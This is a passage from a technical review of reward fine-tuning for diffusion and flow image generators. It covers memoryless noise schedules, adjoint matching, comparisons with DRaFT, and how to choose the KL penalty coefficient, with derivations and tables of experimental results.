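DDPM, the classic sampler for older diffusion models, already works this way. It reverses a chain of noising steps whose final state is $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_T}\,\epsilon$, with $\bar\alpha_T$ close to zero. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues show that, in the limit of many small steps, DDPM's noise level is exactly the memoryless schedule for its own mixing rule. A path penalty on DDPM sampling is therefore nearly free of the initial-noise bias. DDIM, a more popular sampler for the same models, usually adds no noise, and neither does the ODE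 sampler of a flow model, so both need a different schedule during tuning.

### Sampling the tuned model with any noise level

Proposition 1 allows many schedules, but Theorem 1 in the same paper requires χ = 0 if the tuned model is to produce the tilted distribution no matter how much noise is used in sampling, even none. The developer must then tune the model with exactly $\sigma_t^2 = 2t/(1-t)$.

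After fine-tuning, it is safe to switch between noise levels if the network's velocity matches the score of the tilted distribution. This score is the gradient of the log-density of the distribution's partially denoised images.

Tuning with schedule σ adds this term to the sampler's drift:

$$\sigma_t^2\,\nabla\log \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\big[e^{r(x_0)/\beta}\mid x_t\big]$$

Here the average is over the images that the base sampler would reach from $x_t$. For the network to be correct for the tilted distribution, its score must change by the gradient of a similar logarithm, whose average is over all the base images that could have become $x_t$ when noised. The two averages agree if the sampler exactly reverses the noising process, which requires χ = 0. The weights also agree in that case, because the score enters the drift with coefficient $\sigma_t^2$. The averages differ most clearly for a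 deterministic sampler, which reaches only one image from each $x_t$ even though many could have become $x_t$ when noised.

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues do not work out what happens when someone scales the schedule to $\sigma_t^2 = 2\kappa t/(1-t)$, but a one-dimensional case has an exact answer. Let the base model's pictures be standard Gaussian numbers, let the reward be the number itself, and let β = 1. The tilted target is a Gaussian with mean 1. For any κ > 0, the exact optimum has mean 1 when sampled with the schedule used in tuning. To find its mean under the ODE, let q be the correlation between $x_t$ and $x_0$ in the noising process, which rises from 0 at pure noise to 1 at the image. Tuning shifts the ODE's state, measured in standard deviations, by

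$$\int_0^1 \frac{2\kappa}{1+\kappa}\,q^{\kappa-1}\,dq = \frac{2}{1+\kappa}$$

For κ = 1, the ODE also gives mean 1. The Flow-GRPO schedule, $\sigma_t = 0.7\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$, corresponds to κ = 0.49/2 = 0.245, and its ODE images would have mean 1.61, as if β had been 0.62. A model tuned with too little noise can therefore overshoot under deterministic sampling, even if training was perfect.

The theorem assumes a perfectly pretrained base model, continuous time and an exact optimum. In the experiments of Domingo-Enrich and colleagues, the samplers give similar but not identical results. With 200 sampling steps, their base model has an ImageReward of -0.85 under the memoryless schedule and -0.87 under the ODE. After tuning at the largest reward weight, the scores are 0.87 and 0.77. These tuned scores have standard errors of 0.06 and 0.05, so chance could explain part of the 0.10 gap, which is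 small compared with the gain of more than 1.6 from tuning.

### Scaled schedules on a finite grid

Scaling down the memoryless schedule does not by itself make the sampler remember its start. The scaled schedule has $\chi(t) = 2(\kappa-1)t/(1-t)$, and the integral in Proposition 1 is

$$\int_t^u \frac{\chi(s)}{2s^2}\,ds = (\kappa-1)\left[\log\frac{s}{1-s}\right]_t^u$$

As $u$ approaches 1, the expression inside the limit shrinks in proportion to $(1-u)^\kappa$. It tends to zero for every $\kappa > 0$, so in continuous time even a weak schedule removes all dependence on the initial noise.

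No program can add infinite noise, however. Suppose that it adds none until t = 1 - d and then follows the scaled schedule in fine steps. In the Gaussian example, the correlation between the starting noise and the final image is then about $d^\kappa$:

| Distance d from pure noise | κ = 1 | κ = 0.245 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.18 |

At κ = 0.245, reducing the correlation to 0.01 would require d to be about 7 × 10⁻⁹. This figure is also calculated from the proposition and is not a result in the paper.

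The bias is smaller than these correlations may suggest. In the Gaussian example, if the start and the image have correlation ρ, the path optimum sampled with its own schedule has mean $1-\rho^2$ instead of 1. A correlation of 0.32 therefore reduces the intended shift by about 10%, and a correlation of 0.57 reduces it by about a third. For a coordinate with standard deviation S, the correlation is roughly $(Sd)^\kappa$, so features that vary more across images stay correlated with the start for longer. In natural images these are mostly coarse features such as layout, so the bias is probably largest there. This calculation ignores the errors that a real grid of ten coarse steps adds.

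### The cost of large early noise

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues had to modify the memoryless schedule to use it. They tuned a flow model at 512 × 512 resolution with 40 steps of size h = 0.025, and added h to both the numerator and the denominator:

$$\sigma_t^2 = \frac{2(t+h)}{1-t+h}$$

The first step then has $\sigma_t^2 = 82$, which adds noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 to a state with a standard deviation of 1. The offset in the denominator avoids division by zero. The offset in the numerator raises the noise near the image, where the exact schedule barely lets the tuned model depart from the base model. The exact schedule is correct there in theory, but slightly more noise made tuning substantially faster in the paper's experiments.

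Such heavy noise also requires many sampling steps. The same paper tests the base model with different numbers of steps (diversity is the DreamSim distance multiplied by 100):

| Steps | ImageReward, memoryless | ImageReward, ODE | Diversity, memoryless | Diversity, ODE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | -2.28 | -1.39 | 5.1 | 51.3 |
| 20 | -2.28 | -1.02 | 11.3 | 54.7 |
| 40 | -1.38 | -0.92 | 53.6 | 56.5 |
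| 100 | -0.88 | -0.88 | 57.2 | 57.7 |

The two samplers are equivalent with 100 steps, as the theory predicts, but with 10 or 20 steps the memoryless sampler produces poor images that are nearly alike. A training method that generates images in ten steps therefore has to accept either discretization error from the memoryless schedule or, with another schedule, some dependence on the initial noise.

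The evidence that the bias matters for large image models is weaker than the theory. In a one-dimensional demonstration, Domingo-Enrich and colleagues show that tuning with constant noise gives visibly wrong distributions, while the memoryless schedule recovers the target. On the image model, constant noise of σ = 1 gave an ImageReward of 0.009, compared with 0.882 for the memoryless schedule at the same reward weight. They attribute the difference to the bias, but the noise level also changes the strength of the penalty. By the per-step Gaussian formula, a given change in velocity adds least to the path KL under the memoryless schedule. With σ = 1, the same change adds 1.7 times as much at t = 0.1 and five times as much at t = 0.9. The constant-noise run therefore had a stronger penalty as well as a biased target, and a comparison at one reward weight cannot separate the two effects.

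Large early noise also makes the training signal worse. In the method of Domingo-Enrich and colleagues, the regression targets are much larger for the early steps than for the late ones, partly because they are proportional to $\sigma_t$. The early terms therefore outweigh the gradient from the last quarter of the steps, which matters most for the results. To prevent this, they cap each term of the loss, and terms above the cap contribute no gradient. Only about a quarter of the terms from the first ten steps stay below the cap, so the steps that make the final sample independent of the initial noise contribute little to what the network learns.

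Guo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Techniques for Fine-Tuning Flow Models via Adjoint Matching*, remove the noise added during sampling altogether. They object to the "extremely large noise" at the start of memoryless sampling and claim much faster convergence without it. Since the path KL is infinite for a deterministic sampler, they instead penalize the size of the change in velocity, either squared or raised to a higher power. This penalty does not measure how improbable the resulting images are. The penalty for redirecting a starting point that always led to a bad image toward a good one is now finite, so the model does learn. They concede, however, that the result is not exactly the tilted distribution.

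Their main speed-up, from 345 to 32 seconds per update on the 4-billion-parameter model FLUX.2-Klein, comes from computing gradients for only the last few steps, so it is not evidence about the noise. The objection is still plausible, because Domingo-Enrich and colleagues encountered the same weak signal.

### Learning the starting distribution

It is also possible to keep the noise low and correct the starts directly. Uehara and colleagues proposed this in 2024, and Tang, in *Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models via Stochastic Control*, supplied a rigorous treatment the same year. The distribution of starts, ν, becomes something to optimize, with its own KL penalty toward the usual Gaussian. The problem then separates into two stages. The first finds the best process from each start, and with it the value function $\beta\log Z(x_1)$. The second finds the best distribution of starts:

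$$\nu^*(x_1) \propto p_{\text{noise}}(x_1)\,Z(x_1)$$

The factor $Z(x_1)$ cancels the $1/Z(x_1)$ that caused the bias, and Tang proves that the final images follow the tilted distribution exactly. In the two-start example, the sampler would draw B with probability 0.64, and good images would make up 73% of the output. If the start fixes the image completely, B's probability rises to 0.73, and the tilt comes entirely from the new starting distribution.

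This solution works with any noise schedule, but it takes more computation. The developer has to estimate the value function and train a second generative model to produce the starts, since $\nu^*$ is no longer a Gaussian that can be sampled directly. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues object that the method only shifts the work from the images to the starting noise. With the memoryless schedule, $Z(x_1)$ is constant, so the ordinary Gaussian is already the best starting distribution.

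Tang also extends the analysis from KL to f-divergences, a family of measures that average a convex function of the ratio between two densities. For KL, that function is u log u. Tang notes that for a general f-divergence, the controlled process may fail to produce the image-level optimum even when the starting distribution is free to change, so changing the divergence does not offer another way around the bias.

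## Adjoint matching

The memoryless schedule determines which distribution a path penalty leads to, and adjoint matching is a way to train the model toward that distribution. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues introduced both in the same paper. Adjoint matching is a backpropagation method, so the reward must be differentiable. Unlike ReFL and DRaFT-1, it carries the reward gradient back through every sampling step and includes a KL penalty.

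### The algorithm

Each training iteration has four stages:

1. Sample images from the current model with memoryless noise, $\sigma_t^2 = 2t/(1-t)$, and store every intermediate state.
2. Compute the reward gradient at each finished image and divide it by β, which gives $g_0 = \nabla r(x_0)/\beta$.
3. Carry this vector back along the stored path, from the image toward the noise, using only the base model. With $J_t$ the matrix of derivatives of $v_{\text{base}}$ at $x_t$, each step is

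$$g_{t+dt} = g_t - dt\left[2J_t^\top g_t + \frac{g_t}{1-t}\right]$$

4. Update the weights to reduce the squared loss

$$\sum_t \left\|\frac{2}{\sigma_t}\,(v_\theta - v_{\text{base}}) + \sigma_t\, g_t\right\|^2$$

The vector $g_t$ is the lean adjoint (the paper uses the opposite sign). It estimates how a small change to the half-finished image would affect the final reward if the base model handled the remaining steps. The loss on a single path is zero when

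$$v_\theta - v_{\text{base}} = -\frac{t}{1-t}\,g_t$$

The minus sign appears because the velocity points from the image to the noise. Many paths pass close to the same noisy state, each with its own $g_t$, so the network learns the average of these $g_t$ values.

The one-dimensional example from the previous section shows that this works. The base model's pictures are standard Gaussian numbers, the reward is the number itself, and β = 1. Let $D = (1-t)^2 + t^2$ be the variance of the noisy state. The gradient at the image is 1, and carrying it back gives $g_t = (1-t)/D$, so the regression target for the velocity difference is $-t/D$. This equals the velocity for the tilted distribution, a Gaussian with mean 1, minus the velocity for the base distribution, a Gaussian with mean 0. The target is the same on every path, so a single perfect regression would finish the training. With a real image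 model, the lean adjoint depends on the states that the tuned model visits, so the developer has to repeat the four stages many times.

### Why the lean adjoint leaves out the tuned model

The ordinary way to optimize the penalized reward is to differentiate it through the whole sampling process. The exact gradient $a_t$ at an intermediate state accounts for two effects that the lean adjoint ignores. A change to the state alters the corrections that the tuned model makes later, and it alters the KL cost of those corrections. Together, these effects add one more term to each step back:

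$$-\,dt\,\frac{2}{\sigma_t}\,K_t^\top R_t, \qquad R_t = \frac{2}{\sigma_t}(v_\theta - v_{\text{base}}) + \sigma_t\, a_t$$

Here $K_t$ is the matrix of derivatives of the velocity difference, and the vector $R_t$ is what the regression error would be if the target were the exact gradient. At the optimum, this error averages to zero at every noisy state, so the extra term does too. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues therefore drop this term and prove that the resulting loss still has the KL-regularized optimum as its only critical point.

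The proof covers all possible velocity functions, but a real network can represent only some of them. Away from the optimum, the lean gradient also differs from the gradient of the penalized reward, so a run that stops early may not have improved the objective at every step.

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues show that regressing onto the exact gradient gives the same weight updates as the continuous adjoint method, a standard way to differentiate through a process in continuous time. Adjoint matching differs from that method because it drops the extra term. This avoids the backward passes needed for $K_t$, cutting an iteration from 204 to 156 seconds in their experiments. It also keeps the targets much smaller. The cap on large loss terms is 1,000 times higher for the continuous adjoint, and they consider the size of the exact adjoint a major reason why that method does worse.

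### The KL penalty inside the squared loss

The loss has no separate KL term because the penalty appears when the square is expanded. Write Δv for the velocity difference and multiply the squared error at one step by dt/2:

$$\frac{dt}{2}\left\|\frac{2}{\sigma_t}\Delta v + \sigma_t g_t\right\|^2 = \frac{2\,dt}{\sigma_t^2}\,\|\Delta v\|^2 + 2\,dt\;\Delta v\cdot g_t + \text{constant}$$

The first term is the exact KL divergence of a memoryless sampling step, which follows from the Gaussian formula for flow models. The second term pushes the velocity in the direction that raises the reward. β enters only through $g_0$, so doubling β halves the target that the network is trained to match.

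The loss treats the sampled states as fixed, as the KL terms in DPOK and Flow-GRPO do. With the exact adjoint, the gradient would still be correct, because $a_t$ already accounts for how each step affects later KL penalties. The lean adjoint omits that effect, so the gradient is correct only at the optimum.

### What an iteration costs

Adjoint matching avoids storing the intermediate results of the whole sampling process at once. It computes the paths and the lean adjoint without tracking gradients with respect to the weights, and each backward step of the adjoint computation takes one backward pass through the base network. These steps must run in sequence, but the regression can then process many noisy states in parallel.

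Domingo-Enrich and colleagues train on only the last ten of their 40 sampling steps and a random ten of the other thirty. Neighbouring steps give similar gradients, so skipping some loses little. They also replace the final noisy step with a noiseless one before computing the reward gradient, because leftover noise would distort it.

An iteration with 40 images takes 156 seconds on two A100 GPUs, compared with 35 seconds for DRaFT-1. The full run of 1,000 iterations takes about 43 hours.

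### The comparison with DRaFT

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues tested adjoint matching on a 512 × 512 flow model they had pretrained on licensed data, using ImageReward as the proxy reward. They trained each method three times, on a different random set of 40,000 prompts each time, and evaluated every run on 1,000 test prompts. They used HPSv2 as a held-out reward and ClipScore to measure how well images match their prompts.

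The paper multiplies the reward by λ instead of setting β, so β = 1/λ. The table gives results for deterministic sampling without classifier-free guidance. DRaFT-40 is the version of DRaFT that differentiates through all 40 steps.

| Method | ImageReward (proxy) | HPSv2 | ClipScore | Diversity (DreamSim × 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | -0.92 | 17.89 | 28.32 | 56.53 |
| DRaFT-1 | 1.25 | 24.37 | 30.95 | 27.39 |
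| DRaFT-40 | 0.42 | 24.06 | 30.07 | 36.53 |
| Continuous adjoint, λ = 12,500 | -0.25 | 21.34 | 29.49 | 48.41 |
| Adjoint matching, λ = 1,000 | 0.45 | 23.29 | 31.41 | 43.10 |
| Adjoint matching, λ = 2,500 | 0.67 | 24.12 | 31.64 | 39.88 |
| Adjoint matching, λ = 12,500 | 0.78 | 24.49 | 31.65 | 37.24 |

At λ = 12,500, adjoint matching and DRaFT-1 have nearly the same HPSv2 score, with a gap of 0.12 that is smaller than either standard error. Adjoint matching scores about ten points higher on diversity, roughly five times the standard error of the difference. It loses 34% of the base model's diversity, while DRaFT-1 loses 52%. At λ = 1,000, adjoint matching loses 24%, and its gain in HPSv2 is about four-fifths of the gain at λ = 12,500.

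The methods had similar training time but did not reach the same proxy reward. DRaFT-1 scored 0.47 higher on ImageReward but no higher on HPSv2, so it had probably trained past the point where a higher proxy reward still meant better images. Stopping it earlier would have preserved more diversity. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues address this by plotting DRaFT-1 at several iteration counts against adjoint matching at several values of λ, and adjoint matching has the better frontier. But DRaFT-1 had no KL term, so the experiment does not show how much of the advantage would remain if DRaFT-1 had a simple penalty.

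Adjoint matching's advantage looks smaller against DRaFT-40, which also has no KL term. Adjoint matching is clearly ahead on ClipScore, but DRaFT-40's HPSv2 score is within error of adjoint matching's at λ = 2,500, and its diversity is only 3.4 points lower, with standard errors of about 1.6 on each figure. Differentiating through only one step may therefore account for much of DRaFT-1's loss of diversity, though DRaFT-40 also trained for fewer iterations (1,500 instead of 4,000).

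HPSv2 is imperfect evidence of quality here because it is the same kind of model as ImageReward and probably shares some of its errors. All the results come from one proprietary base model. Adjoint matching's advantage over DRaFT-1 also depends on the number of sampling steps at inference. With 10 steps, the two methods differ only in diversity, while with 100 or 200 steps the gap is wider than with 40.

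### Distance from the tilted distribution

The continuous adjoint method and adjoint matching have the same optimum at the same λ. Their final ImageReward scores differed by a full point, so at least one was far from the optimum when training stopped.

A calculation suggests that adjoint matching was also far from the exact optimum. Suppose that, for some prompt, a fraction f of the base model's images score above a certain level. A model that produced only those images would have an image-level KL of log(1/f). At λ = 12,500, β is 0.00008, so even for f = 10⁻¹⁰⁰ the penalty would be 0.018 points of ImageReward. The exact optimum's penalized reward is at least as high as this model's, so its average ImageReward would be at most 0.018 below that level.

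The tuned model averaged 0.88 with its training sampler. For this to be the optimum, images scoring above about 0.9 would have to be rarer than one in 10¹⁰⁰ in the base model for a typical prompt, which is hard to believe. At λ = 1,000 the penalty is larger, but keeping only the best image in a million would still incur a penalty of only 0.014 points. The model tuned at that λ averaged 0.55.

The limited number of iterations is therefore probably a major reason these models stayed near the base model. Capping the loss terms and the size of each weight update may also have helped. The measured frontier is still a valid comparison of training procedures, but it does not show how diverse the tilted distribution is at these values of β. At λ = 12,500, the exact optimum would probably be much less diverse than the model Domingo-Enrich and colleagues trained.

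### A deterministic variant

Guo and colleagues adapted adjoint matching to ODE sampling in 2026, giving up the exact tilted distribution. They carry the reward gradient back through the base model's ordinary velocity and penalize the velocity difference with $\|\Delta v\|^p/(p\lambda)$, where p is 2, 4 or 6. The size of the resulting target is

$$\|\Delta v\| = (\lambda\,\|g_t\|)^{1/(p-1)}$$

where $g_t$ is now the gradient of the unscaled reward. With p = 2, a gradient eight times larger gives a target eight times larger. With p = 4 the target only doubles, so the correction is spread more evenly over the sampling steps. The exponent also changes the meaning of λ. On the smaller of their two models, the best reward multipliers they report for p = 4 and p = 6 are 10¹³ and 10¹⁵, while they use 10⁵ for p = 2.

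Guo and colleagues support training only the last few steps by citing *Reward Score Matching* (2026), which found that successful gradient-based methods put more weight on the less noisy steps. They also analyse a Gaussian example in which the ideal correction is largest close to the image. In that example, however, the starting noise has a higher variance than the images. If the variances are equal, the correction peaks at t = 0.5, and if the images have the higher variance, it peaks closer to the noise. By this reasoning, training only the last steps suits fine detail but neglects coarse features such as layout.

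They tuned FLUX.2-Klein at 256 × 256 pixels for 500 iterations. The proxy reward this time was HPSv2, on a scale 100 times smaller than in the table above. LPIPS measures the average difference between images made from the same prompt, and coverage estimates how much of the base model's range of images the tuned model still produces.

| Method | HPSv2 (proxy) | ImageReward | LPIPS | Coverage | Seconds per iteration |
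|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.290 | 1.07 | 0.505 | – | – |
| DRaFT-1 | 0.458 | 1.56 | 0.401 | 0.080 | 25 |
| ReFL | 0.466 | 1.47 | 0.431 | 0.047 | 24 |
| Last step only, p = 2 | 0.413 | 1.47 | 0.448 | 0.376 | 32 |
| Last step only, p = 4 | 0.449 | 1.52 | 0.420 | 0.204 | 32 |
| Last step only, p = 6 | 0.470 | 1.53 | 0.424 | 0.139 | 32 |
| All 20 steps, p = 2 | 0.382 | 1.16 | 0.449 | 0.262 | 345 |

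The variant that trains only the last step with p = 2 is close to DRaFT-1 with an added penalty. Both push the last velocity along the reward gradient, but DRaFT-1 has no term pulling it back toward the base model. Comparing them therefore approximates the test missing from the original paper. With the penalty, the proxy reward rises by 0.123 instead of 0.168, and coverage is nearly five times higher.

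Part of that benefit comes from accepting a lower reward. At a proxy reward similar to DRaFT-1's, the p = 4 version has 2.5 times the coverage but only slightly higher LPIPS. The p = 6 version has a slightly higher reward than ReFL, three times the coverage, and slightly lower LPIPS. All the tuned models are still far from the base model, with recall of at most 0.13 measured against the base model's images.

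Guo and colleagues also compared the ODE and SDE versions on SiT-XL/2, a 675-million-parameter model that generates images from ImageNet classes. This experiment better indicates whether removing the noise helps. When they trained all 50 steps, the ODE version reached an ImageReward of 0.19 and the SDE version -0.08. When they trained only the last ten, the scores were 0.45 and 0.49. Restricting training to the later steps raised the SDE version's score by 0.57, about twice the gain from removing the noise, and eliminated the ODE version's advantage. It also reduced the time per iteration from 84 to about 47 seconds.

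*Value Gradient Guidance for Flow Matching Alignment* (2025) presents another method for deterministic control. According to Guo and colleagues, it learns the gradient of the value function by solving a partial differential equation, instead of propagating a reward gradient back along each path.

### Tests on open models

The SiT experiments also independently test the original stochastic method. Guo and colleagues trained on all steps with three noise schedules, including the memoryless schedule with the infinite noise at its start cut off. A schedule with variance $\sin^2(\pi t)$ gave the highest reward and the best diversity, even though it does not lead to the tilted distribution. The memoryless schedule penalizes a given change in velocity least, so a stronger penalty cannot explain its lower reward. The result supports Guo and colleagues' objection to the memoryless schedule's large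 early noise.

Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*, used adjoint matching on four open ImageNet generators: SiT, JiT, REPA and RAE. Their paper shares an author and a laboratory with the original adjoint matching paper, so it is not an independent replication. They used a new numerical method for the memoryless SDE, which they describe as essential for stable training.

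Their reward has an unusual advantage, which is that the tilted distribution is known in advance. They train a classifier to tell real images from the base model's images, and use its estimate of $\log(p_{\text{data}}/p_{\text{base}})$ as the reward. If that estimate were exact, tilting the base model with β = 1 would give the distribution of the real data:

$$p_{\text{base}}(x)\,e^{\log(p_{\text{data}}(x)/p_{\text{base}}(x))} = p_{\text{data}}(x)$$

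In practice the classifier uses only features from a pretrained vision model, so tuning can correct only differences that appear in those features. The Fréchet distance to real images still provides a check that is unavailable with ordinary preference rewards.

At β = 1, without guidance, the tuned models came closer to the real data in 15 of 16 combinations of generator and feature space. For REPA, the distance in the classifier's features fell from 159 to 58. But the best results came with the reward multiplied by 5 to 10 rather than the theoretical value of 1, possibly because the classifier underestimates the differences or because training stops short of the optimum, as it seems to have done in the original experiment. At a multiplier of 20 the tuned model covered less of the real data, and at 40 it had collapsed.

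Beltran-Velez and colleagues also tuned these generators on ImageReward. Raising the reward multiplier from 1 to 40 repaired some malformed objects, but it also made the images brighter and whiter despite the KL penalty. Tuning on the classifier reward before ImageReward reduced this drift and gave higher HPSv2 scores for the same amount of drift. Part of the improvement developers seek from a preference reward may therefore be a correction toward the original data, which a classifier can provide with less distortion of colour and brightness.

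## Choosing the KL coefficient

The KL coefficients in the experiments described so far range from 0.00008 to 3, and Jena and colleagues tried values up to 50. Much of this spread comes from differences in units. β converts divergence into units of reward, so its scale depends on how both quantities are measured.

### Converting β between papers

Suppose that a training method divides the reward by a number σ and the penalty by a number m. It then maximizes

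$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{r}{\sigma}\right] - \beta'\,\frac{\mathrm{KL}}{m}$$

Multiplying everything by σ leaves the optimum unchanged and gives the coefficient for the raw reward and the full KL divergence:

$$\beta = \frac{\beta'\,\sigma}{m}$$

In GRPO, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards in a group. If the code averages the penalty over the coordinates of the latent image, m is the number of coordinates. If it also averages the penalty, but not the reward term, over sampling steps, m is the number of coordinates times the number of steps.

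For example, DPOK used β = 0.001 with the raw ImageReward score in its single-prompt experiment, and its published objective sums the penalty over coordinates and steps. A developer might want the same strength in a GRPO-style method where the group's rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the code averages the penalty over the 16,384 latent coordinates of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The coefficient would then be 0.001 × 16,384 / 0.5, or about 33. If the code also averages the penalty over 50 steps, the coefficient would be about 1,600.

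Comparing penalty coefficients can also require a conversion that depends on the loss function. In *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a penalty coefficient of 0.1 for text rendering and 0.01 for a mixture of rewards, but the ratio of penalty to reward was 0.1 in both cases. This is because their loss has a second coefficient, 1 for text rendering and 0.1 for the mixture, which scales the model's implicit reward R, an estimate of how much more probable the tuned model makes an image than a moving reference does. Training fits R to the normalized reward r by minimizing (r − R)². Only the cross term, −2rR, pushes the model toward higher rewards, and it is proportional to the second coefficient, so dividing the penalty coefficient by the second coefficient gives the ratio.

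Changing β cannot correct for differences in timestep weights, because it scales the penalty by the same factor at every step. Ping and colleagues note that earlier code for Coefficients-Preserving Sampling omits the division by twice the noise variance. At their noise setting with ten equal steps, the omission multiplies the penalty by about 1.2 for a step ending at t = 0.8 and by 0.018 for a step ending at t = 0.1.

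### The square-root frontier

Plotting the reward against the divergence a run reaches is more informative than reporting β, because β depends on so many choices. For small tilts, the best possible curve has a simple form.

Fix a prompt, and let μ and V be the mean and variance of the reward over the base model's images. Expanding the normalizing constant of the reward-tilted distribution gives

$$\log Z \approx \frac{\mu}{\beta} + \frac{V}{2\beta^2}$$

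The average reward under the tilt is the derivative of log Z with respect to 1/β, so the gain over the base model is about V/β. The KL divergence is the tilted average reward divided by β, minus log Z, which comes to about V/(2β²). Eliminating β gives

$$\text{reward gain} \approx \sqrt{2\,V\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

No other distribution with the same image-level KL has a higher average reward. Doubling the reward gain requires four times the KL, so reward rises fastest per unit of KL near the base model. With many prompts and one β, V is the reward variance within each prompt, averaged over prompts. It excludes differences in average reward between prompts because tuning cannot change the user's prompt.

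The earlier example, in which the base model makes photographs with probability 0.9 and paintings with probability 0.1 and only paintings earn a reward of 1, has V = 0.09:

| β | KL (nats) | True gain | Square-root formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.055 | 0.051 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 0.64 |

The formula works well at β = 2 but underestimates the KL for larger tilts, because the variance rises as paintings become more common. If paintings were common from the start, the formula would overestimate the KL instead. The true KL also has a maximum of log 10, or 2.30 nats, which it reaches when every image is a painting. Lowering β beyond that point has no effect.

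A score between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, so the formula gives a gain of at most √(KL/2). This limit holds for a tilt of any size, by Pinsker's inequality, so it is useful for checking published divergences.

Ping and colleagues raised the score of the 9-billion-parameter model FLUX.2-Klein on GenEval2, a successor to GenEval, from 25.4 to 85.1 out of 100. On a 0-to-1 scale, this gain of about 0.6 requires a KL divergence from the base model of at least 0.71 nats. They report 0.00017 per step, or 0.0024 over 14 steps, which is about 300 times smaller than that minimum. Averaging over latent coordinates would explain the gap. Their training sampler also adds noise at only three steps, and the other steps are deterministic, so they have no finite divergence to include. The reported figures can still rank runs that use the same sampler, but they are not path KLs in nats.

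### Why the proxy rises and quality may not

As β falls, the average proxy reward rises at a rate equal to its own variance under the current tilted distribution:

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathrm{Var}(r), \qquad \frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[q]}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathrm{Cov}(q, r)$$

The mean proxy reward cannot fall along the ideal frontier because its rate of change is a variance, which is never negative. Mean true quality q can fall, because its rate of change is its covariance with the proxy. For a small tilt, mean quality changes by about ρ√(2 KL) standard deviations, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and quality among the base model's images for one prompt.

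That correlation describes typical images, but tuning moves the model toward images that were rare. Suppose 90% of the base model's images are ordinary, with a reward and a quality of 0. Another 9.9% are good, with a reward and a quality of 1. The remaining 0.1% contain an artefact that the scorer overrates, so they have a reward of 2 but a quality of −1.

| β | KL (nats) | Average proxy reward | Average quality |
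|---|---|---|---|
| no tuning | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 1/3 | 1.36 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| 0.2 | 4.18 | 1.56 | −0.19 |

The proxy looks almost perfect at β = 1, but by β = 0.2 most images contain the artefact. The proxy's curve doesn't show where quality starts to fall, so a developer needs other measurements to choose a coefficient.

### The sweep by Jena and colleagues

Jena and colleagues ran the best-known coefficient sweep on older models. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL, a larger successor, on PickScore and on HPSv2, using DRaFT-1 with a penalty on the squared difference between noise predictions. They tried coefficients of 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50. Each run took four hours on eight H100 GPUs, so the full sweep over both models and both rewards took about 1,000 GPU-hours.

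SDXL produced its best-looking images at a KL coefficient of 10. Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at values that worked well for SDXL, and its images looked best at 0.1. That was the smallest value tested, so the best setting for Stable Diffusion 1.4 may be lower.

Image size could explain only a small part of this hundredfold difference. SDXL's latents contain 65,536 numbers at the resolution used, four times as many as Stable Diffusion 1.4's. If the code averages over coordinates, a given coefficient is four times weaker on SDXL, which leaves a factor of 25 unexplained. The two models also had different samplers and guidance weights.

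The breakdown is odd because a larger coefficient moves the optimum closer to the base model, which works well, so the failure must lie in the optimization. One possible cause is that a large coefficient makes the loss steep, but the AdamW optimizer rescales its gradients and so does not take correspondingly smaller steps. Every run also used the same constant learning rate. If overly large steps are the cause, a lower learning rate would have allowed Stable Diffusion 1.4 to train at higher coefficients, and the value of 0.1 is weak evidence of how much regularization the model needs.

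Jena and colleagues judged the best settings by eye. Their 36-participant user study compared unregularized DRaFT with their own method of blending the two models during sampling, but did not include the runs with a KL penalty.

### Sweeps on flow models

*Preserving Pretrained CFG Structure in RL for Diffusion Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three KL coefficients for each of four rewards on the flow model Z-Image, using a training method based on DiffusionNFT. The table shows the reward at each coefficient and the DeQA quality rating at the lowest and highest.

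| Training reward | Untuned | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | DeQA at 0.0001 | DeQA at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.258 | 0.938 | 0.953 | 0.952 | 3.24 | 3.17 |
| PickScore | 0.713 | 0.842 | 0.842 | 0.830 | 3.71 | 3.47 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.218 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.350 | 4.05 | 3.38 |
| Three rewards combined | 1.157 | 1.456 | 1.456 | 1.407 | 3.87 | 3.51 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that a stronger penalty gives no consistent improvement. Sharpness and prompt fidelity sometimes rose and sometimes fell, but the DeQA quality rating fell under all four rewards. This is probably because the penalty pulls the model toward the untuned Z-Image without guidance, which has a DeQA rating of only 3.02, compared with 3.92 at a guidance weight of 5.

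The sweep also covers only the weakly regularized end of the frontier. Raising the coefficient a hundredfold never reduced the reward gain by more than 17%, so none of these runs shows what happens when the penalty seriously restrains training. None of the metrics measures diversity.

Results from smaller sweeps favour the penalty more. Zhu and colleagues found that stronger penalties slowed training but usually gave better-looking images, again judged by eye. Ping and colleagues found that a coefficient of 0.001 gave a higher final GenEval2 score than no penalty, without lowering the other rewards.

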